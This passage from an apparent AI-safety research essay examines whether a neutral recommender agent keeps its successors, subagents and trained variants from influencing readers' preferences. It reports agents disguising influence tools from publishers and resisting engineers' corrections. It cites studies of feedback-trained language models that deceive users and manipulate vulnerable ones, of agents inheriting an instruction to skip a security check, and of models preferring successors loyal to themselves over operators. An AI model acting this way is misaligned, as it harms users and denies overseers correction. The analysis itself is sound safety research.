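Leaving the reader alone is better in both rows, so the recommender doesn't campaign, even though campaigning would make the second row far more likely. This works much like the fixed weights discussed in the section on managing the news. Thornley accepts that his agents have some incentive to manage the news too. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that very unlikely events can dominate the agent's choices, because the agent ignores how likely each row is.

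Such an agent might still create subagents that resist shutdown, and Thornley concedes that this is hard to rule out. He replies, first, that an agent that wants help can simply copy itself, and the copies will share its lack of preference. To make a capable helper without that trait, it would probably have to run a training process, and it would then face the problem of getting the helper to do what it wants. Second, he argues that hiding such subagents would mainly serve to delay the agent's own shutdown. The agent won't sacrifice anything for that, so people would probably notice the subagents and step in.

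The first reply is reasonable for an agent that builds its helpers from scratch. But a recommender can also use an existing tool, which may cost less to run than another copy of the recommender.

The second reply works less well for influence than for shutdown. Suppose again that a headline tool narrows readers' taste and saves 0.5 per reader. A publisher that notices the effect will probably remove the tool and keep the recommender running. The recommender would then lose the 0.5 whether or not taste had narrowed, so it would be willing to give up 0.1 to disguise the tool. Thornley recognises that secrecy can benefit an agent when people would fight its project without shutting it down. He thinks people are unlikely to respond this way, because they could just shut the agent down. But when a profitable product has one bad component, people are most likely to remove the component and keep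 the product running.

### How large a stake, and in what?

An agent with no stake in neutrality chooses its successor based on whatever small drawbacks happen to differ between the options. Giving the agent a stake gives it something to defend, and how it does so depends on exactly what lowers its score.

The charge of 0.11 per reader, which outweighed an influencing successor's advantage of 0.1, could become a penalty in the agent's own objective. A designer could attach it to several things:

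| The agent loses 0.11 per reader if | It will then give something up to | Unwanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Its own objective changes | Keep its neutral objective | It resists engineers who want to correct the objective |
| A successor influences readers, whoever installed it | Have neutral successors | It resists engineers who install a different program |
| A program that it built or hired influences readers | Choose neutral programs | It may persuade somebody else to install an influencing one |
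| Anything at all influences readers | Keep readers on the reference course | It shields them from advertisers, teachers and friends |

An agent given the last of these penalties is no longer neutral, because it tries to keep people's existing preferences from changing. If a reader took up a new interest after talking to a friend, the change would count as a loss, and the recommender might hide the friend's posts to prevent it.

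The case for a small stake is that its effects are limited in the same way as its benefits. An agent that loses 0.11 will not give up more than 0.11 to avoid the loss. If resisting the engineers costs more than that, it will let them proceed. The designer needs

saving from an influencing successor < stake < cost of resisting correction.

Designers can widen this range by making it harder for the agent to resist. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a stop button for an agent that may use its normal reward only while a remote centre keeps sending signed permission messages. People stop the agent by telling the centre to stop sending them. To prevent this, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. Similar arrangements could protect the engineers' ability to rewrite a recommender.

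The first objection is that the agent's stake adds up across readers. Building a successor is a single decision that affects every reader, so for a million readers the stake is 110,000. The agent may lose far less than that by blocking one group of engineers, which is also a single act. The designer has to know both the saving and how much the agent would lose by resisting, and both will change. A more capable agent will usually lose less by resisting, so a stake that was harmless at first may later be large enough to make it resist.

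If the designer chose a poor reference course, such as one in which people's tastes never change, an agent with a stake in staying neutral will defend that mistake along with its neutrality. The guarantee of *Corrigibility Transformation* also no longer applies in full, because an objective that scores the agent's future objectives can reward preventing updates for its own sake. The transformation would still remove the agent's other reasons for avoiding updates, but not this one.

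One compromise is to exempt authorised changes from the penalty. The agent would then turn down the Bribal Cat but accept a correction from its engineers, much as the agent in the first grid world distinguished between the two kinds of tile. But the exemption gives the agent a new reason to influence the engineers, because it avoids the penalty and gains the 0.1 if they authorise the influencing successor. The compromise therefore works only if the agent's neutrality covers the engineers' preferences as well as the readers'.

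The argument for giving the agent a small stake in neutrality is strongest for programs that it builds or hires. In that case, a modest penalty corrects a choice the agent would otherwise make almost at random, and the agent has no direct reason to resist its engineers. The argument is weakest for the agent's own objective, because that is what people are most likely to need to change. No one has published a proof that any of these penalties would keep a chain of successors neutral about people's preferences.

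### Successors too complex to predict

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent knows what its successor will do. But a successor is usually worth building because it is better than its maker at something, so its maker may be unable to predict its decisions.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that no general test can fill this gap. Suppose a successor runs an arbitrary program in the background and starts a campaign only if that program ever finishes. Predicting whether the successor will ever campaign then requires knowing whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so no procedure can decide for every successor whether it will ever break its rules. The paper extends the result to several proposed methods of supervising AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a judge.

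It may still be possible to check a particular successor. An agent could restrict itself to designs simple enough to verify, though it would give up some ability. It could also check a successor's behaviour for only a limited period. The paper finds that checking a fixed number of steps can be done in a reasonable time, and that the check can keep the successor's code private.

The finite result formally applies to successors with zero chance of a violation within the period. Random trials can't distinguish a zero chance from a very small one, so it is safer to read the result as "rarely" than as "never". If 3,000 trial runs show no campaign, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean about a thousand campaigns among a million readers. A successor could also behave well for the whole test period and start a campaign after it ends.

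An ordinary maximiser doesn't have to predict a cleverer successor's moves if it knows that the successor has the same goal and pursues it more skilfully, just as a weak chess player can expect a strong program to win without foreseeing how. A neutral agent can't rely on the same reasoning. It can expect its successor to score well, but under compensation or a path-specific objective, a successor can score well and still influence people a great deal. The successor's skill may even increase that influence, since a better forecaster finds more ways to influence readers as a side effect.

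The neutral agent also has no reason to find out. Suppose that the recommender can install a complex successor worth 6, which has a 20% chance of influencing readers, or a simple one worth 5.9 that is certainly neutral. Without a stake, it picks the complex one whatever an audit might reveal, so the audit is worth nothing to it. Now suppose that an influencing successor would cost it 0.5. The complex successor is then worth 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.9, the same as the simple one. If it audits first and switches only when the result is bad, it expects

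0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5.9 = 5.98.

So the agent would give up as much as 0.08 for the audit. The best argument for a stake may be that it gives the agent a reason to look for problems its designers never thought of.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* warns that an agent with an imperfect model of the world will tend to exploit the model's errors unless it penalizes options with uncertain results. An agent that compares thousands of possible successors will tend to pick one that its model overrates. If it also uses the model to predict how each successor will influence people, it is likely to pick one whose influence the model has missed, particularly when influence makes the successor perform better.

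When prediction fails, the usual fallback is for people to correct the system, and the veto in *Corrigibility Transformation* is meant to keep that possible through any number of generations. The paper acknowledges that a system can do permanent damage before anyone updates it. This problem is worse for influence than for most faults, because the successor may already have changed the preferences of the people who would have to ask for the correction.

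## Can training bring back influence that no agent chose?

In the cases so far, the recommender has written, hired or bought its successor. Most machine-learning systems instead come from training, which tries many variants of a program and keeps the ones that get the best results. If influencing people improves the results, training will favour variants that do so, even if nothing in their objectives rewards influence.

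Suppose a publisher runs 100 copies of a neutral recommender with small random differences between them. One has the quirk of showing several articles on the same topic in a row. This happens to narrow readers' taste, so its readers bring in revenue of 10 instead of 6. Every month, the publisher replaces the 20 recommenders that earn the least with one copy of each of the 20 that earn the most. If the quirk always puts a recommender at the top, the number that have it grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and reaches 100 after nine months. All of them still have the original neutral objective.

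A neutral agent that trained its successor could make the same mistake. A path-specific objective would score each variant by the clicks it would get if readers' taste followed the reference course. Nobody can observe those clicks, but revenue is easy to measure, so the agent might select variants by revenue and thereby select partly for influence.

### How an outer loop undoes short-sightedness

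Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this effect in small simulations. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning program causes in its own inputs, such as a change in the readers whose clicks it predicts. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if some behaviour would improve the program's performance but its learning method would not lead it to that behaviour, even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation has a hidden incentive to change its readers, because the benefit comes later.

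The experiments tested whether such incentives stay hidden when a second training process, the *outer loop*, adjusts the first. The main outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, much as the publisher does in the example.

In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers and is scored on its squared error. Each number averages zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A guess just above 0.5 is enough, and it adds about 0.25 to the expected error now. A program that learns only from its present error should keep guessing zero.

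In the second test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains ½ immediately, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A steady cooperator therefore gets 0 per step and a steady defector gets −½. A program that learns only from its present reward should defect. Defection is the desired result here, because a program that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own future situation.

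The programs almost always passed both tests without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. The reward and the programs' own short-sighted learning rule were the same in both cases.

Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the programs do, so it favors giving up reward now for more reward later. They tried a different outer loop that learned from the total reward over an interval, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

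The second explanation is a correlation, and it applies even when the interval is a single step. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is probably receiving the reward for having done so. Cooperating programs therefore tend to have high scores, and the outer loop copies programs with high scores. Cooperation can also arise this way without an outer loop. Q-learners that gave no weight to the future ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although the experimenters had to set up the starting conditions specially to get this result. A Q-learner was also the earlier example of a program that ignores interruptions because of a false assumption, so this kind of ignorance can evidently disappear without anyone intending it.

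### The same effect in a news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Whenever it shows a user an article, that type of user becomes more interested in the topic. Users who like what they see visit more often. In each of 20 trials, the team ran 20 recommenders with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every 10 steps.

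Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically accounted for nearly all the visits.

Every recommender causes some drift in this simulation, and a more accurate one may cause more, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with population-based training changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. Only fairly strong recommenders seem able to exploit the incentive, so a test on weak ones would have missed it.

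The simulation's designers describe it as extremely crude. The pattern held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a recommender makes its readers easier to predict, a different recommender then gets the benefit. In the two small tests, swapping brought the failure rate close to the rate without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

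On the news site, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift when combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues believe this is because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations differ from one copy to the next. The method also weakens the incentive without removing it because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps and can then benefit from its earlier influence.

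### Selecting on a neutral score

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the same news site. They changed the score that decides which recommenders the outer loop copies, so that it estimated how well a recommender would have done if users' interests had followed a reference course. They tried the three kinds of reference course described earlier. The default policy was to show random articles, and the rule for how interests usually change was that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. They ran each version 100 times for 2,000 steps.

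Users' interests had drifted less by the end with any of the three than with ordinary population-based training, and the random-article version did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was similar throughout, at roughly 10% to 24%. The mix of users changed as much as before, which was intentional because Farquhar and colleagues consider it legitimate to win users' loyalty through good service.

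Even the ordinary recommenders caused a drift of only a few hundredths, on a scale where 0 means interests haven't changed and 1 means they have nothing in common with the original ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its practical importance.

Context swapping seemed to limit drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

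This connection between accuracy and drift limits what a neutral score can do. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, and in this simulation people come to like whatever they see. Removing the incentive to change users' interests doesn't affect this process. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* describes the wider problem as an *impact incentive*, which an agent has over anything its best behaviour predictably changes, whether as a means to its goal or as a side effect. A path-specific objective deals only with changes that are a means to the goal.

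This is why, as mentioned earlier, a path-specific objective is safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm. A single counterexample can show that this condition fails, but it is hard to prove that it holds. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A neutral recommender would show that content because it is interesting.

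The same limit applies to the publisher's 100 recommenders. If the neutral score gives the quirk no advantage, about one recommender in a hundred will still have it, apart from chance variation. But if all 100 had the quirk from the start, the neutral score would leave it in all of them.

### When the data fit two explanations

Even this limited protection depends on calculating the neutral score correctly. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a case where a program can learn a model that fits all its data and still brings the influence back.

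A mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. Suppose a longsword and a more expensive mace are equally good, and players know this at first. Someone who loses to a skilled opponent with a mace will conclude that the mace is better and buy one. To remove the incentive to choose opponents for this effect, the designer has the program predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

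But the lost match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. In the program's data, the players who have learned about maces are exactly the ones who overrate them, so the data can't show whether the knowledge or the overrating leads to the purchase. If the program attributes the purchase to the ranking, then with the ranking held fixed it predicts that the player will buy the longsword, so it has no reason to choose the opponent with the mace. If it attributes the purchase to the player's knowledge, it predicts that the player will buy the mace, and it chooses that opponent as before.

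The difficulty arises whenever the protected variable and another variable have *mutual information*, meaning that knowing one helps you predict the other. If the expensive weapon were a second sword that players used in the same way, they would learn the same skills whichever opponent the program chose, and the designer's fix would work. In the recommender's case, a series of articles about chess may both teach a reader the game and give them a taste for it. A model that attributed the reader's later clicks to knowledge would count them in full.

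More data might help, but the informative cases may be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a player who learns about the mace without changing the ranking because they are an artist who buys weapons for their looks. The program would then base its treatment of everyone on the artist. Armstrong and Gorman also expect learned models to remain biased towards the actions that were best before the fix.

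One commenter proposed also holding the player's knowledge fixed, and then any other variable that causes the same problem. The commenter conceded that each addition makes the program worse at its job, and that choosing opponents at random would be simpler. Armstrong and Gorman instead mention Armstrong's original compensation, which depends on a random future event that has no mutual information with anything the agent can affect now. But there is no such event for a reader's taste, as there is for the signal from a button.

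When the model is right, the method can prevent influence. The same commenter gives the example of a site that plans a sequence of five posts. A user clicks through to each cat post with a probability of 50%. The first panda post has only a 40% chance of getting a click, but after that the user likes pandas and will click on all the others. The expected number of clicks is

- 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 for cats;
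- 5 × 0.4 = 2 for pandas.

A click-maximiser shows pandas. An agent that holds the user's opinions fixed expects only 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats. To do this, it needs to know what the user thought before seeing any posts, but real sites mostly have click records from people whom earlier posts had already influenced. Learning from only the first post each person sees would avoid this problem but discard most of the data.

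### Language models that learn from approval

Companies can also train language models on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from that year. In each round, simulated users rated their conversations with the current model, and the researchers trained its successor on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

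The first model had safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds, its successors encouraged users to act on harmful desires, agreed with extreme political opinions and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Some tried to talk users out of a trip after the booking tool failed.

The test closest to influence on preferences simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards. The models learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the proportion of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic as a model of all users. But in a separate test with a simulated therapist, the model learned to recognise easily led users even though they made up only 2% of the total. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone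 else appropriate advice.

Williams and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning in private. Some of it looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever the training had rewarded. So a model may come to influence people without planning to, and an inspector who looked only for a plan might miss the influence.

The two remedies tested worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The models started out with safety training, not a neutral objective, and the ratings rewarded influence directly. The experiments therefore show that selection by approval can produce influence, but they don't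 show how well a neutral objective would withstand that selection.

Training on reactions can also reinforce behaviour that merely accompanies them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to get more "love" reactions from users. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and 2.8% with aggressive training, and the models asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to give this reaction at the end of a conversation, so the models learned to end conversations. Saying goodbye is mostly harmless, but the correlation works like the one in the prisoner's dilemma test. Training could reinforce a habit that changes users' preferences in the same way, even if no one rewarded the change itself.

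### What one model passes to the next

Hao and Ho (2026) write in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* that models increasingly generate training data, evaluate trial versions and steer training runs for their own successors.

Experiments show that safeguards can weaken when systems modify themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated. One agent had avoided phishing websites but lost this caution completely.

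Unwanted traits can also persist. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites its own instructions and those of a second agent that does the work. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tampered test tasks in that study led the first agent to add an instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and kept writing insecure code, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. An instruction that influences readers could outlast the conditions that first made it useful in the same way.

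Pu and colleagues also report that when agents evolved in a simulated bidding contest, selection favoured forms of deception that carried over to other settings. They further report that agents that stored what users had told them became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) in new conversations.

None of these experiments measures whether neutrality about influence passes from a model to its successor, and there appears to be no published test of this. Pu and colleagues say there is limited evidence on the wider class of systems that revise their own improvement methods and then reuse the revised methods.

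The nearest result is from Hao and Ho, who examined whether models pass on a different trait. They trained five openly available models on short dialogues that define what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, it refers to the model's preferences, its goal, its family of models, its numerical parameters or the running program. The dialogues contained no wishes and no description of how a successor should be.

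The models then answered questions about hypothetical situations, including how to set up a more capable successor. In 96% of their answers, untrained models chose a successor that follows its human operator. Models that identified with their preferences did so only 41% of the time. They made the successor a continuation of themselves 43% of the time, and 17% of the time they had it put their own instructions above the operator's. In another situation, they could change the mix of training examples for a successor, and 67% of the time they increased the share that taught their own idea of what "I" means.

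The theoretical neutral agent, by contrast, has no reason to make its successor like itself. A model of this kind might pass on neutrality about influence if that were one of its preferences. But these models were also 24 percentage points more likely than untrained ones to refuse to have their preferences replaced. A penalty for changes to the agent's objective has the same problem, because whatever protects neutrality can also lead the agent to resist correction.

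The evidence for this is still weak. The models chose between fixed options in imagined situations, another language model classified their answers, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The trait was also an idea about identity, which may spread differently from a way of valuing outcomes. In a third situation, models that identified with their preferences kept those preferences in the successor 96% of the time, but untrained models did so 98% of the time, so the training can't explain that choice.

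It is also unclear whether developers would want a model to insist on neutral successors. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question about a model that can make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own values. The paper counts following the developers' specification as the aligned answer, even if the model's own preferences do not survive. By that standard, a model would be wrong to make its successor neutral when the specification called for something else.
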